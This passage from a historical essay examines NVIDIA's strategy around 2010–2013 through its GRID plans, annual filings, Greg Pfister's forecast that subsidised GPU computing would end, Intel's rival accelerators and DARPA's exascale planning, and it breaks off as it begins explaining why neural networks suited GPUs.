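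- **$5 billion for GRID.** NVIDIA planned to start with games and then sell to companies that wanted to give their employees virtual workstations. A GRID appliance with eight GPUs cost nearly $25,000, or about $40,000 in its largest version, plus a yearly software licence that would bring NVIDIA $300 or more per GPU.

Neither figure was for Tesla. At the lower price, $5 billion would buy about 200,000 appliances containing a total of 1.6 million GPUs, while the Titan supercomputer had fewer than 19,000. So NVIDIA foresaw that customers might put enormous numbers of GPUs into data centres, but it expected the GPUs to render graphics.

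"Our strategy, ultimately, is to light every single pixel," Huang said, and he predicted 5.5 billion high-definition displays by 2017. Where NVIDIA could not supply the chip behind a display, it planned to stream to that display from a server. Huang told investors that NVIDIA was not yet a cloud computing company or a mobile computing company. He used a film to illustrate even the speed of Volta, a planned GPU whose memory was to deliver a terabyte per second. He said that it could process a whole Blu-ray film in a fiftieth of a second.

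### The annual filings and the 2013 letter

American companies file a yearly report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which they describe their business, strategy and risks. In NVIDIA's *Fiscal Year 2011 Form 10-K* (2011), high-performance computing was one of three areas of strategic investment, alongside visual and mobile computing. The next two filings came out on either side of the ImageNet result of autumn 2012, NVIDIA's *Fiscal Year 2012 Form 10-K* (2012) some months before it and NVIDIA's *Form 10-K* (2013) some months after:

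| | Filing for FY2012 | Filing for FY2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Markets or businesses | GPUs, professional products, consumer products | Gaming, enterprise, mobile, cloud |
| Main uses of Tesla | Supercomputing centres, oil exploration, drug discovery, weather simulation, pricing of derivatives | Bioscience, mechanical and fluid simulation, energy exploration, computational finance |
| Strategy for GPU computing | "Revolutionize High Performance Computing with Tesla and CUDA" | "Revolutionize Computing with the Parallel Processing Capability of the GPU" |
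| New businesses | Tegra, Icera modems | GRID, the SHIELD handheld game console |

The list of Tesla's uses hardly changed, and both versions closely resemble the customers of 2009. In the earlier filing, NVIDIA planned to focus on "these and some other key markets", without naming the others, and to keep building up software tools and a community of developers. When it described its business a year later, it did not mention machine learning, though it anticipated televisions that respond to voice commands and cars that drive themselves out of parking garages as future uses for Tegra.

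High-performance computing had become less prominent by then. NVIDIA now called itself "a visual computing company" and listed supercomputing as one of four industries within its enterprise market, next to design, film and virtual desktops. The "cloud" market consisted of GRID. But the strategy for GPU computing had become broader. NVIDIA dropped "High Performance" from the strategy's heading and wrote that its work was "an important step to the future of how computing will be done." That statement may be less prophetic than it now looks, because the examples that accompany it are nearly the same as the year before: molecular dynamics, image processing, X-ray reconstruction and financial risk.

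Huang's next letter to stakeholders, in NVIDIA's *2013 Annual Review* (2013), is dated April 2013, about six months after AlexNet's win. He did not mention machine learning, deep learning or neural networks. He wrote that he was especially proud of SHIELD and GRID, and welcomed NVIDIA's entry into the LTE market, which forecasters expected to reach 150 million units that year and to grow by 50 percent annually. He included self-driving cars in a list of things that people could design with the help of computer graphics.

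Huang devoted three paragraphs to GPU computing. Titan led the TOP500, and Tesla's revenue had grown 37 percent. People had downloaded CUDA 1.7 million times, up from about 700,000 at the end of 2010, and more than 600 universities taught it, up from 269 in December 2009. He wrote that "the era of GPU-accelerated computing has arrived" and named fluid dynamics and drug discovery as its uses.

Huang's April 2013 letter to shareholders is good evidence that NVIDIA still wanted investors to value graphics, on as many screens as possible. It is weaker evidence of what the company knew. Huang was writing about products that NVIDIA was selling or about to sell, so he would not have mentioned a few researchers training neural networks on gaming cards, even if he had heard of them.

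## Why did some supercomputing experts expect cheap GPU computing to end?

In 2010 Greg Pfister, a former IBM engineer, predicted that GPUs would soon become much more expensive for scientists. He thought that sales of cheap graphics cards covered most of the cost of designing NVIDIA's chips, and that Intel and AMD were about to make those cards unnecessary. The cheapest cards probably did lose buyers over the next few years, but NVIDIA's revenue from GPUs kept growing.

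Many people already believed that games kept scientific computing cheap. *The Return of the Vector Processor* (HPCwire, 2009) gave the size of the video market as one reason to think well of GPUs. Torvalds (2008), the creator of Linux, had argued more generally that the way to do scientific computing was to use lots of cheap hardware, and that hardware was cheap when companies mass-produced it for some other purpose. Pfister asked what would happen if that other purpose went away.

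### Pfister's forecast

Pfister had been a distinguished engineer at IBM and was now affiliated with Colorado State University, according to ITPro's *Intel and AMD to kill off affordable supercomputer graphics?*. On 11 August 2010 Pfister (2010), in *Nvidia-based Cheap Supercomputing Coming to an End*, argued as follows:

1. Scientists liked GPUs for their price as well as their speed. He quoted Sharon Glotzer of the University of Michigan, who called it "ridiculous" that $500 could buy 2 gigaflops. (She presumably meant teraflops, since a $599 GeForce had offered 346 gigaflops in 2006.)
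2. The price was low because NVIDIA spread its fixed costs, which stay the same however many chips it sells, over a huge number of cheap graphics cards.
3. In 2011, Intel's Sandy Bridge and AMD's Llano would put graphics circuits on the same piece of silicon as the CPU. Intel's latest chips still used two pieces in one package and made the graphics piece with an older manufacturing process, so the change would bring a large gain in speed.
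4. These integrated graphics only had to be passable, because the buyer got them for nothing. The PC maker even saved money, with one chip fewer to mount and wire up.
5. NVIDIA's low-end market would therefore disappear by the end of 2011.
6. GPUs for science would then have to pay their own way. Their prices would rise, and NVIDIA would become "a much smaller company".

Pfister did not expect supercomputing to fill the gap. That market was growing, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was putting $25 million into an exascale project led by NVIDIA. But he reminded readers that DARPA had also supported Thinking Machines, a supercomputer maker that went bankrupt in 1994.

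Pfister soon found more evidence. In September, his *Intel Graphics in Sandy Bridge* (2010) cited tests in which an early Sandy Bridge chip ran World of Warcraft and other popular games adequately at a low resolution. When some readers told him that NVIDIA's programming tools were far better than Intel's, he agreed, but replied that Intel's inelegant processors had already beaten several better-designed rivals because they sold in larger numbers. In November, his *Nvidia Past, Future, and Circular* (2010) cited sales data showing that the average price of NVIDIA's products had fallen since the previous quarter. The company was becoming more dependent on low-end products just as AMD began to ship its first chips with built-in GPUs.

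The same reasoning had once favoured NVIDIA. *The Problem for High-end Hardware*, a set of slides from 1999, noted that a $200 graphics board matched the previous year's $1,000 board. It put the market for boards costing several thousand dollars at less than $50 million a year, too little to pay for new high-end chips. NVIDIA was then one of the companies making the cheap boards. Pfister expected integrated graphics to undercut NVIDIA as those boards had undercut the expensive ones.

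### The design cost per chip

In November 2010, NVIDIA's Sumit Gupta said that developing new GPU products, a fixed cost, required $500 million to $1 billion every year, and that NVIDIA used one GPU for GeForce, Quadro and Tesla (De Maesschalck 2010, *NVIDIA sees no danger from Intel HPC accelerator*). The range is plausible, since NVIDIA wrote in its FY2010 annual report that a state-of-the-art GPU required hundreds of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars.

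Tesla brought in about $100 million in FY2011, which would have covered between a tenth and a fifth of that bill, even if the chips had cost nothing to make. The table divides the bill over two illustrative volumes:

| Yearly development cost | Per chip, over 50 million chips | Per chip, over 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $10 | $10,000 |
| $1 billion | $20 | $20,000 |

The smaller volume is roughly right for Tesla, since $100 million in sales at about $3,000 per GPU is about 33,000 GPUs. Adding $10,000 to the price of each GPU would more than quadruple it.

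A company that sold only to scientists would not spend this much. It could release a new design every three or four years and skip the laptop versions. In 2005, Dally estimated that a custom scientific processor would cost only $5–10 million to develop, or $100–200 per chip over 50,000 chips. But such a chip could not have used the expensive circuit design and manufacturing that made GPUs fast. The real increase would have been between these extremes.

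Pfister admitted that he could not say how large the price increase would be. In an opinion piece for *International Science Grid This Week*, he offered a "somewhat wobbly data point", which *GPU-based Supercomputing Could Face Price Hikes* reported in the trade press. He compared a PlayStation 3 with a computing appliance that IBM had custom-built for supercomputing, and found that the appliance cost about ten times as much. But revenue from games also helped keep the PlayStation's price down, so the ratio overstates the effect of volume alone.

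### Who pays the fixed costs?

A reader commenting on Pfister's August post objected that NVIDIA made its money from expensive cards. The serious gamers, engineers and video editors who bought them would not switch to integrated graphics, the reader argued, so the new chips from Intel and AMD threatened NVIDIA's sales of old designs but not new ones.

Pfister replied with an argument he credited to Torvalds. Even if all the profit comes from expensive cards, the cheap ones still subsidize them by covering some of the fixed costs.

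Pfister and his critic could both be right, because the profit on a product depends on how the company divides its shared costs. A better guide is the product's contribution, which is what it earns beyond the cost of making and selling it. Take an imaginary company that spends $800 million a year on design and divides this equally among its chips:

| Product | Chips sold | Contribution per chip | Total contribution | Share of design cost | Profit or loss |
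|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap cards | 40 million | $10 | $400 million | $639 million | −$239 million |
| Expensive gaming cards | 10 million | $60 | $600 million | $160 million | $440 million |
| GPUs for science | 50,000 | $2,000 | $100 million | $1 million | $99 million |
| Total | 50.05 million | | $1,100 million | $800 million | $300 million |

Dropping the cheap cards would turn the company's $300 million profit into a $100 million loss, even though the cards lose $239 million on paper. The company would give up $400 million in contribution and still have to spend $800 million on design.

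The example also exposes a gap in Pfister's forecast, because losing the cheap cards would reduce the subsidy for science without ending it. If scientists alone had to make up the $100 million, each of their GPUs would have to contribute $4,000 instead of $2,000. But the company could also raise the price of its gaming cards by $10, or drop the designs it had made only for the low end. The subsidy would end only if integrated graphics replaced the expensive gaming cards as well, and Pfister himself wrote that the 2011 chips would not run high-end games well.

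### Replies from the HPC press

*Pure GPU Based HPC Coming to an End?*, from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, accepted the cost argument for notebooks and other low-end uses. It argued that supercomputing was different because the vector units Intel and AMD were adding to their CPUs were still far slower than a modern graphics card. Pfister had asked who would pay for the graphics card, and the speed comparison doesn't answer that. HLRS also wrote that almost every machine on the current TOP500 list had a large number of GPU nodes, but the November 2010 list had at most 28 systems with GPUs.

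According to the trade-press report on Pfister's article, NVIDIA could build its own integrated chip. NVIDIA might combine ARM processors with a CUDA-capable GPU, much as it combined them with smaller GPUs in Tegra, or work with another CPU maker.

A writer for VizWorld, a site about computer graphics, expected NVIDIA to become almost irrelevant for cards under $100 but to remain relevant above that price. He also wondered whether supercomputer builders would still want a 200-watt Tesla card once every CPU came with a GPU. A reader replied that an integrated GPU as fast as a Tesla would probably draw about 200 watts too.

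### Larrabee and Cell

Intel had tried to enter NVIDIA's market itself. In July 2008 Pat Gelsinger, a senior vice president at Intel, told the magazine Custom PC that CUDA would become an interesting footnote in the history of computing. He argued, as quoted in TechPowerUp's *Intel Downplays the Growing Popularity of NVIDIA CUDA* (2008), that the industry kept producing ideas that promised a tenfold or twentyfold speedup but required a new programming model, and that this requirement had always proved "insurmountable". According to Engadget's *Intel exec says NVIDIA's CUDA will be a "footnote" in history*, his example was Cell, the processor in the PlayStation 3, which programmers still barely understood years later.

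Intel's alternative was Larrabee, a graphics chip made of many small cores that ran Intel's usual x86 instructions. HPCwire's *Nvidia* (2008) reported that NVIDIA called Larrabee just a reaction to CUDA. Intel hoped to sell Larrabee as a graphics processor in 2010 and showed it running at one teraflops in late 2009, but then held it back. *The New Dawn of HPC* (Maher, 2010) explained that Intel had not reached the graphics performance it had promised or made the chip easy enough to program. An Intel graphics director later said that doing every graphics function in software was impractical and had also hurt performance per watt.

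Gelsinger was right that a new programming model was a heavy burden, and Cell is a good example. Cell had a mass market in game consoles, and 12,240 chips of one version powered Roadrunner at Los Alamos, once the fastest computer in the world. But IBM did not release a successor to that version, and Los Alamos shut Roadrunner down in 2013. Pfister also used Cell as a warning. When a reader told him how popular NVIDIA was with programmers, he answered that Cell had once been popular too.

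But Cell was a weak comparison for CUDA, because NVIDIA kept producing faster chips that ran the same programs. Consoles gave Cell a large market, but Sony needed the same chip for the life of the console, so console sales gave IBM little reason to pay for a faster one every year or two.

### Gupta's case against Intel

Intel turned the Larrabee design into a supercomputer accelerator called MIC (Many Integrated Core), which it sold as Xeon Phi from 2012. Without a graphics card to sell, Intel was now in the position Pfister had predicted for NVIDIA.

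Gupta made the same argument in November 2010, in the interview where he gave the development costs. Without consumer and professional graphics as an "economic engine", he could not see how anyone could afford to develop such a chip. He added, in remarks that Softpedia (2010) quoted, that high-performance computing was a relatively small market and that companies serving only that market had come and gone. Gupta and Pfister agreed that graphics sales made GPUs cheap, but disagreed about whether NVIDIA would keep those sales.

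Pfister thought Intel would have a partial subsidy, since it could reuse parts of its x86 designs. Intel also had a reason to spend the money that Gupta's argument left out: even an accelerator that lost money could be worthwhile if it protected sales of Intel's Xeon processors. Joe Curley, who marketed Intel's products for supercomputing, told Pfister in 2011 that technical computing made up about a third of the company's server business and was very profitable. Money that those customers spent on NVIDIA's accelerators might otherwise have gone to Xeons.

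Intel's main selling point for MIC was that customers could keep their old programs and only had to recompile them, which means translating the same source code for the new chip. At an Intel press briefing in late 2011, Robert Harrison of Oak Ridge said that the laboratory's applications had at least five million lines of code, most of which would probably never run on GPUs. In *20 PFLOPS vs. 10s of MLOC* (2012), Pfister found this puzzling, because Oak Ridge was about to fill Titan with GPUs. One explanation he considered was that MIC would cost too much without a gaming market to support it. Programs could also need more work after recompiling. An Intel engineer told Pfister about one that took a day to get running on MIC and three more to use the chip's wide vector units, which supplied most of its speed.

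Intel set the price at $2,649 in November 2012. Pfister's *Intel Xeon Phi Announcement (& me)* (2012) called this more than a Tesla, which he put at under $2,000, but added that he had heard of a price above $3,000 for the newest Tesla. Developers of scientific software compared real purchases on the day of the announcement, in a mailing-list exchange that includes Rupp (2012). The last column divides price by bandwidth:

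| Product | Price | Memory bandwidth | Price per GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Tesla 2090 | over $3,000 | 177 GB/s | about $17 |
| Intel Xeon Phi | $2,649 | 320 GB/s | about $8 |
| AMD Radeon HD 7970 (gaming card) | $500 | 288 GB/s | under $2 |

The Tesla was an older model, so the comparison is a little unfair to NVIDIA. Even so, Intel could evidently sell an accelerator at a competitive price without a graphics business, though it may not have recovered its costs at that price.

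That same month, Gupta said Intel was several years behind in accelerators, eWeek reported. SemiAccurate, a technology news site, disagreed and called Xeon Phi a "death blow" to NVIDIA's hopes in supercomputing. Intel had an early success when China's Tianhe-2, which used Xeon Phi, became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2013, according to The Register's *Intel widens Xeon Phi HPC coprocessor lineup* (2013). But few other supercomputers used it. 3DTested's *At Nvidia's GTC event, Pat Gelsinger reiterated that Jensen 'got lucky with AI'* says Xeon Phi was not widely adopted because GPUs were becoming better at general-purpose computing through CUDA and similar software. Intel began to discontinue the line in 2018.

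Gupta's conclusion was therefore correct in the long run, but this does not prove that his reasoning was. Xeon Phi could have failed because it was too expensive to develop for a small market, or because customers had already rewritten their programs for CUDA. Years later, as Intel's chief executive, Gelsinger said things would have been very different if Intel had not cancelled Larrabee shortly after he left, according to PC Gamer's *Intel CEO laments Nvidia's 'extraordinarily lucky' AI dominance*. But Intel cancelled only the graphics card and kept developing the design for supercomputers for most of a decade.

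### NVIDIA's revenue after the forecast

Pfister gave up his end-of-2011 deadline in May of that year. His *Sandy Bridge Graphics Disappoints* (2011) described new tests in which Intel's integrated graphics came last in every game, often with fewer than 15 frames per second at medium settings. Intel expected its next chip, Ivy Bridge, to be 30 percent faster, but Pfister thought reaching the speed that people had expected of Sandy Bridge would take an improvement of 200 to 300 percent. NVIDIA was even earning extra money from people who added its cards to Sandy Bridge PCs. "I just didn't think that uptick, of all things, was going to happen," he wrote. He still believed that integrated graphics would eventually take over the low end, and that CUDA hardware would then become more expensive.

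NVIDIA had explained three years earlier why this might take so long. Intel was promising to make its integrated graphics ten times faster by 2010. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Analyst Day*, NVIDIA answered that this would only match graphics cards already sold for less than $100 in 2008. Games would keep getting more demanding, so "passable" graphics in 2010 would have to be much faster than in 2008.

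NVIDIA's accounts show what happened to its sales. The first column of figures includes Quadro and Tesla as well as GeForce:

| Fiscal year | GPU revenue without chipsets | Chipset revenue | Total company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2011 | $2,659 million | $687 million | $3,543 million |
| FY2012 | $2,990 million | $197 million | $3,998 million |
| FY2013 | $3,228 million | $24 million | $4,280 million |

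NVIDIA's GPU revenue without chipsets and its total revenue both grew by 21 percent in two years. Tesla can explain only part of this growth. If Tesla revenue reached the $200 million that NVIDIA had expected for FY2012, it grew by 36.5 percent to about $273 million the following year. That would account for roughly $170 million of the $569 million increase in GPU revenue. In its *CFO Commentary on Annual and Fourth Quarter Fiscal Year 2013 Results*, NVIDIA credited the growth in FY2013 largely to GeForce GTX, its more expensive gaming range. Its notebook GPU revenue rose by 26 percent, and it sold many of these GPUs for laptops with Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which already had built-in graphics.

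NVIDIA's chipset business, which brought in $710 million in FY2008, did collapse. A chipset connects the processor to memory and other devices, and many of NVIDIA's included a basic GPU. Intel's newer processors took over much of a chipset's work, including the graphics, which is the process Pfister described. But Intel also disputed NVIDIA's right to make chipsets for those processors. NVIDIA stopped developing chipsets in 2009, while the case was in court, but went on selling older models. In January 2011 the two companies signed a settlement covering the lawsuit and their 2004 chipset licence, but NVIDIA did not return to the business. The dispute would have shrunk the business even without integrated graphics, so its collapse is poor evidence for Pfister's forecast.

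Under the settlement, Intel agreed to pay NVIDIA $1.5 billion over six years (NVIDIA, 2011). NVIDIA counted $264 million of this as revenue in FY2013. If its chipsets had a 40% gross margin, they contributed about $275 million in gross profit in FY2011, so Intel's payments nearly replaced that contribution. The payments helped cover NVIDIA's fixed costs, although Intel's integrated graphics had been expected to end the subsidy.

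Pfister's narrower claim, that cheap cards would disappear, may have been partly right. Revenue can't show whether it was, since NVIDIA could earn more by selling fewer cheap cards and more of the expensive ones. The growth of GTX and NVIDIA's record profit margins would fit such a shift. *Financial Analysts Say Intel Killed the Discrete Graphics Card*, a discussion on the Tom's Hardware forum, quotes a review in which Intel's integrated graphics easily beat AMD's cheap Radeon HD 7450. The reviewer doubted that low-end cards still had a future.

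Total shipments don't help much either. TechPowerUp reported that more than 125 million graphics chips and CPUs with graphics shipped in the first quarter of 2011, an average of almost 1.45 GPUs per PC. That implies nearly 40 million more GPUs than PCs, so many buyers had both integrated graphics and a second GPU.

Prices for scientists do not appear to have risen as predicted. A Tesla GPU cost roughly $3,000 in the Hess and Bloomberg examples of 2009. One of Pfister's readers was using a $2,400 Tesla in 2010, and the Tesla 2090 cost a little over $3,000. These are different models, but each new generation was faster, so the price of a given amount of computing fell.

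Pfister had said in September 2010 that NVIDIA's prices for supercomputing products were already comparable to Cray's. If so, NVIDIA was charging high prices while it still had the subsidy. His reader noted that the $2,400 Tesla had the same architecture as a $500 gaming card, and SemiAccurate, a harsh critic of NVIDIA, claimed that some GPUs cost ten times as much in their professional versions. Error correction and Tesla's other extras probably don't explain the whole difference, and NVIDIA seems to have based the price mainly on what laboratories and companies would pay. The low price that Pfister wanted to preserve for "the masses" was the price of a gaming card, which scientists could still buy if they didn't need error correction and fast double precision.

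## What did supercomputing planners expect future machines to be used for?

From 2004 to 2012, supercomputing planners expected future machines mainly to run larger, faster and more detailed simulations. They predicted fairly accurately that chips would have huge numbers of simple arithmetic units and that electricity would be the main limit. Intel and a group at Berkeley expected machine learning, in which programs learn from data, to become important. The committee behind the best-known plan for future supercomputers had reviewed the Berkeley report but gave machine learning no separate role, and neither did NVIDIA in its own designs.

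### DARPA's exascale study

In 2007 DARPA asked a committee led by Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame whether ordinary progress would make computers a thousand times more capable by 2015. The committee included Bill Dally, then at Stanford, and engineers from Intel, IBM and Cray. It reported in September 2008, and *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reprints the full text.

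The committee considered machines of three sizes: a data-centre system, a departmental system of one or two racks, and a few chips that could fit in an aircraft. The largest had to exceed one exaflops, or 10¹⁸ operations per second, on Linpack in 64-bit arithmetic. It could occupy up to 500 racks, and its electronics could draw up to 20 megawatts.

The committee concluded that existing trends would not lead to such a machine, and named four challenges:

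- **Energy and power.** This was the hardest. The committee expected that moving data would take far more energy than calculating with it.
- **Memory and storage.** Each petabyte of memory would need about a million chips, and the largest machines would realistically need tens of petabytes or more.
- **Concurrency and locality.** Clock speeds had stopped rising, so the machine would have to carry out about a billion operations at once. Programs also had to keep data close to where they used it.
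- **Resiliency.** A machine with more parts fails more often. Operators guarded against failures by regularly copying the memory to disk, which could already take up half the running time on machines with a lot of memory.

The report "sent shock waves" through the HPC community, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*. The next year, in the talk *The Future of GPU Computing*, Dally (2009) summed up its main finding as "over 100MW for an Exaflop" if designers simply extended current architectures.

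The committee found that even a machine built like IBM's efficient Blue Gene would miss the efficiency target by a factor of ten, which implies about 200 megawatts. Its most aggressive design, which used circuits that nobody had yet tried commercially at that scale, still missed by more than a factor of three. Kogge (2009) put that design at 67 megawatts, with 166 million processor cores in 583 racks.

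The committee paid little attention to GPUs. On page 28 it described the GeForce 8800 and CUDA in two short paragraphs and called GPUs an attractive target for scientific and other non-graphics work. But GPU designers were already working on two of the four challenges the committee had named, energy and concurrency.

### The uses in the DARPA study

The committee chose its test programs from work that American agencies were already running. They included a weather model called WRF, an aircraft design program called AVUS, and a model of the oceans. It then described four ways to use a thousandfold increase in computing:

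| Use of the extra computing | Example |
|---|---|
| Cover a larger area in the same detail | Model the whole atmosphere as finely as a single hurricane |
| Solve the same problem faster | Forecast a hurricane's track in minutes instead of days |
| Simulate a longer period | Run a local weather model over centuries |
| Add finer detail | Include breaking-up currents near the coast in an ocean model |

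All four start from a problem that scientists could already solve on a smaller scale. NVIDIA's 2009 market estimate had a similar limitation, because it started from what customers already spent.

The committee did allow for unforeseen uses, writing on page 13 that new applications might use "algorithms that are unknown today". Its example was very large graphs, networks of linked items that would stay in memory permanently. A program that follows links through such a graph jumps around in memory and does little arithmetic, so it would be a poor match for a GPU.

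The words "machine learning" and "neural" do not occur in the chapters that define exascale machines, review earlier studies and discuss applications (pages 5–26 and 61–83). Several tasks that neural networks later took over do appear there:

- **Page 11:** a surveillance system that detects events in data from drones and other sensors, then looks for longer-term trends.
- **Page 17:** data mining, and the searching and categorizing of pictures from the growing number of digital cameras and phones.
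- **Page 25:** "knowledge discovery" and image and video processing, which an earlier defence panel had called especially important.

The committee knew that computers would need to make sense of pictures and other data. It did not discuss doing this by training a program on examples, or suggest that such training might need a supercomputer.

It also predicted that programs would become less regular, stating on page 66 that "the days of very regular, simplistic, applications are over". This was a reasonable view of scientific computing, where researchers were combining several physical models and refining their grids unevenly as a simulation ran. But training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying dense matrices, which is one of the most regular kinds of computation.

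The committee's calculations show why it cared so much about irregular programs. It estimated that if arithmetic and memory became 1,024 times faster but communication between processors did not speed up, the weather model WRF would run only about 180 times faster, because the small share of its time spent on communication would not shrink. If only arithmetic became a thousand times faster, the aircraft program AVUS would run less than fifty times faster. Linpack gained far more than either, and the committee called it "pathologically useless" as a guide to other programs. That was fair for weather and aircraft programs, but Linpack would have been a better guide to neural networks than WRF.

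The committee took much of this outlook from earlier studies. One of those it reviewed, the National Research Council's report on supercomputing, listed twelve areas of application and also left out neural networks. The report found that many scientific fields would need a thousand times more computing within five years. Existing users needed so much more computing that planners had little reason to look for new users.

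### Intel, Berkeley and machine learning

Two earlier efforts had taken machine learning seriously. In 2005, Intel grouped the programs it expected to need much more computing under the name "recognition, mining and synthesis" (RMS). Recognition meant building a mathematical model from data, which is machine learning. Mining meant searching for instances of the model, and synthesis meant creating new ones, as in computer graphics. For example, a program could learn from scans what a tumour looks like, search other scans for tumours, and simulate how one might grow.

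Researchers from several fields met at Berkeley for almost two years to discuss what parallel computers should be designed for. In *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* (2006), they argued that the industry's plan to double the number of cores with each generation might work for systems of two to eight processors, but would probably bring diminishing returns beyond that.

The Berkeley group looked for "dwarfs", patterns of calculation that many programs share, instead of predicting particular programs. It started with seven patterns that Phil Colella had identified in scientific computing, such as dense and sparse linear algebra and calculations on grids. It then asked specialists in other fields what was missing. HPCwire's *Our Manycore Future* (2007) reported that the group added six patterns after looking at machine learning, databases, games, embedded computers, general-purpose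 programs and Intel's RMS applications.

The additions show what kind of machine learning the group had in mind. Three of them were common in learning programs of the time:

- **Dynamic programming** builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones. Speech recognition programs used it to find the most likely sequence of words.
- **Branch and bound** searches through many possible solutions and drops any group that cannot beat the best one found so far.
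- **Graphical model inference** works with a network of probabilities. A medical program might use it to calculate how likely a disease is, given a patient's symptoms.

Neural networks had no pattern of their own, but most of the computation in training them is dense linear algebra, which was already first on the list because scientists used it. A chip designed to run all the patterns well would therefore have suited neural networks, even though the group had not planned for them specifically.

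Both groups wanted many simple cores. The Berkeley group thought a chip could hold a thousand or more. HPCwire reported that Intel's prototype, with 80 simple cores, reached a teraflops on less than 70 watts. It also reported that Intel implied the commercial versions would use cores compatible with its existing processors. Larrabee, Intel's unsuccessful graphics chip, followed that plan.

Intel and Berkeley correctly expected learning from data to become a major reason to buy parallel computers, several years before it did. But RMS was so broad, covering web search and computer graphics as well as learning, that almost any popular new use of computers would have fitted it. Intel also needed a reason for ordinary customers to buy chips with many cores.

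The DARPA committee repeated only part of this. On page 24, it quoted the report of a 2005 conference on computer architecture, which said that applications for recognition, mining, synthesis and entertainment "could be the dominant workloads." Its summary of the Berkeley report, on pages 25 and 26, mentioned the patterns and the thousand cores but left out machine learning. The committee chose no machine learning program for its own tests.

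### NVIDIA's Echelon design

Dally had moved to NVIDIA by the time he presented the DARPA findings in November 2009, and he also sketched an NVIDIA exascale machine for 2017. Each node would combine 2,400 GPU cores and 16 CPU cores on one chip. With 49,152 nodes, the machine was to reach two exaflops in single precision on about 10 megawatts. In double precision, each node could do only 13 teraflops, or about 0.64 exaflops for the whole machine, which would not have met the committee's definition of exascale.

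DARPA started a programme called Ubiquitous High Performance Computing (UHPC) in 2010, and Richards and Campbell wrote that the exascale studies had significantly influenced it. Its goal was a petaflops in a single rack that drew no more than 57 kilowatts. NVIDIA's entry was Echelon. HPCwire's *Taking a Disruptive Approach to Exascale* (2011) reported a warning from Anant Agarwal of MIT that any two of performance, efficiency and ease of programming would be relatively easy to achieve, but all three would be hard.

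In slides on Echelon, NVIDIA (2011) gave the energy that chips of the time used for each double-precision operation. Multiplying by 10¹⁸ operations per second gives the power that an exaflops would take:

| | Energy per operation | Power for one exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| CPU in 2011 | about 2,000 picojoules | 2,000 megawatts |
| GPU in 2011 | about 300 picojoules | 300 megawatts |
| Exascale target | 20 picojoules | 20 megawatts |

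The first two rows cover only the processors, while the target covers the whole machine. NVIDIA expected smaller transistors to improve efficiency about fourfold and wanted another fourfold improvement from better circuits, chip designs and software. Together, these gains would bring the GPU down to about 19 picojoules.

Much of the energy saving had to come from moving data less. In Dally's 2009 figures, a 64-bit operation took 50 picojoules, sending one number across the chip took ten times as much, and sending it off the chip took twenty times as much. Echelon therefore placed small memories close to its arithmetic units and let software control what went into them.

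An Echelon chip was designed to deliver 16 teraflops in double precision. A cabinet of 128 chips would reach two petaflops on 38 kilowatts, twice the speed that UHPC required, on two thirds of the power it allowed. About 500 cabinets would make an exaflops machine that drew 19 megawatts. These figures were goals that NVIDIA's engineers could not yet meet, because they assumed a manufacturing process that the company expected in 2017.

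The design also favoured some programs over others. Memory would deliver 1.6 terabytes per second to each chip, so a program would have to do 80 operations for every 64-bit number it fetched to keep the arithmetic units busy. NVIDIA's Tesla C2050 of the time needed only about 29. Matrix multiplication could do that many operations per number, but many simulations could not. NVIDIA acknowledged that older programs would run faster but would not have enough parallelism to use the whole machine.

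NVIDIA did not connect this design with neural networks. Neither set of slides contains the words "machine learning" or "neural". The 2011 slides sort Tesla's customers into oil and gas, education and research, government, life sciences, finance, and manufacturing. "Machine vision" appears once, under manufacturing, and "video analytics" once, under government. In 2009, Dally listed similar fields and a software library for vision.

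At the end of the 2011 slides, NVIDIA predicted that "all future interesting problems will be cast as throughput workloads", meaning work in which the total amount done matters more than how long any single step takes. It also expected CPUs to shrink to a corner of the chip. This was a good forecast of the kind of calculation that would matter, and NVIDIA could make it without knowing which problems would need it.

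### The Department of Energy and the software roadmap

The Department of Energy, which was to buy many of the largest machines, planned them around its scientific programmes. It held workshops from November 2008 to October 2009 to identify uses for exascale computers. The first four fields in the Exascale Initiative Steering Committee's list are climate science, high-energy physics, nuclear physics and fusion energy. *A DOE Laboratory plan for providing exascale* (Stevens, White and colleagues, 2010) gave the goal as "simulation and modeling and analysis" by 2020. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* (2010) set stricter limits for the machine itself, which was to cost less than $200 million, use less than 20 megawatts and be delivered in 2018.

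These planners felt no need for a new use because climate research alone could occupy an exascale machine. Global models of the time typically divided the Earth's surface into cells about 200 kilometres across, which is far too coarse to show individual clouds. Scientists wanted cells of one kilometre, which would require 40,000 times as many columns of air as well as shorter time steps. The model also had to run a thousand times faster than real time, so that simulating a century would take about five weeks.

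The International Exascale Software Project brought together laboratories and universities from several countries to plan the software for such machines. *Building the IESP Roadmap* (Lucas, Beckman and colleagues, 2009) lists five trends that the software had to handle: more concurrency, less reliability, tight limits on power, different kinds of processor in one node, and changes in memory and storage. The abstract in insideHPC's *Roadmap* (2011) names GPUs among the new hardware that existing software could not fully exploit, but does not mention machine learning. This omission is less significant than the one in the DARPA study, because the project was meant to coordinate software development, not to predict what scientists would compute.

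In 2017 The Next Platform, a trade publication on large computer systems, described the use of deep learning in supercomputing as "something few saw coming three years ago". By then researchers were training neural networks on simulation results so that the networks could replace parts of the simulations. The Next Platform noted that laboratories had chosen GPUs for machines such as Summit, Oak Ridge's successor to Titan, before anyone knew how important deep learning would be.

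## How did neural networks come to run on GPUs?

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices of 32-bit numbers, and gaming cards did this very fast for their price. From 2004 on, a few researchers tried running neural networks on these cards, mainly to recognize handwriting and pictures. The approach drew wide attention only after a University of Toronto team won the 2012 ImageNet contest with networks trained on gaming cards.

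### Training as matrix multiplication

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The weights, also called parameters, start random. The training program runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the answers are, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error.

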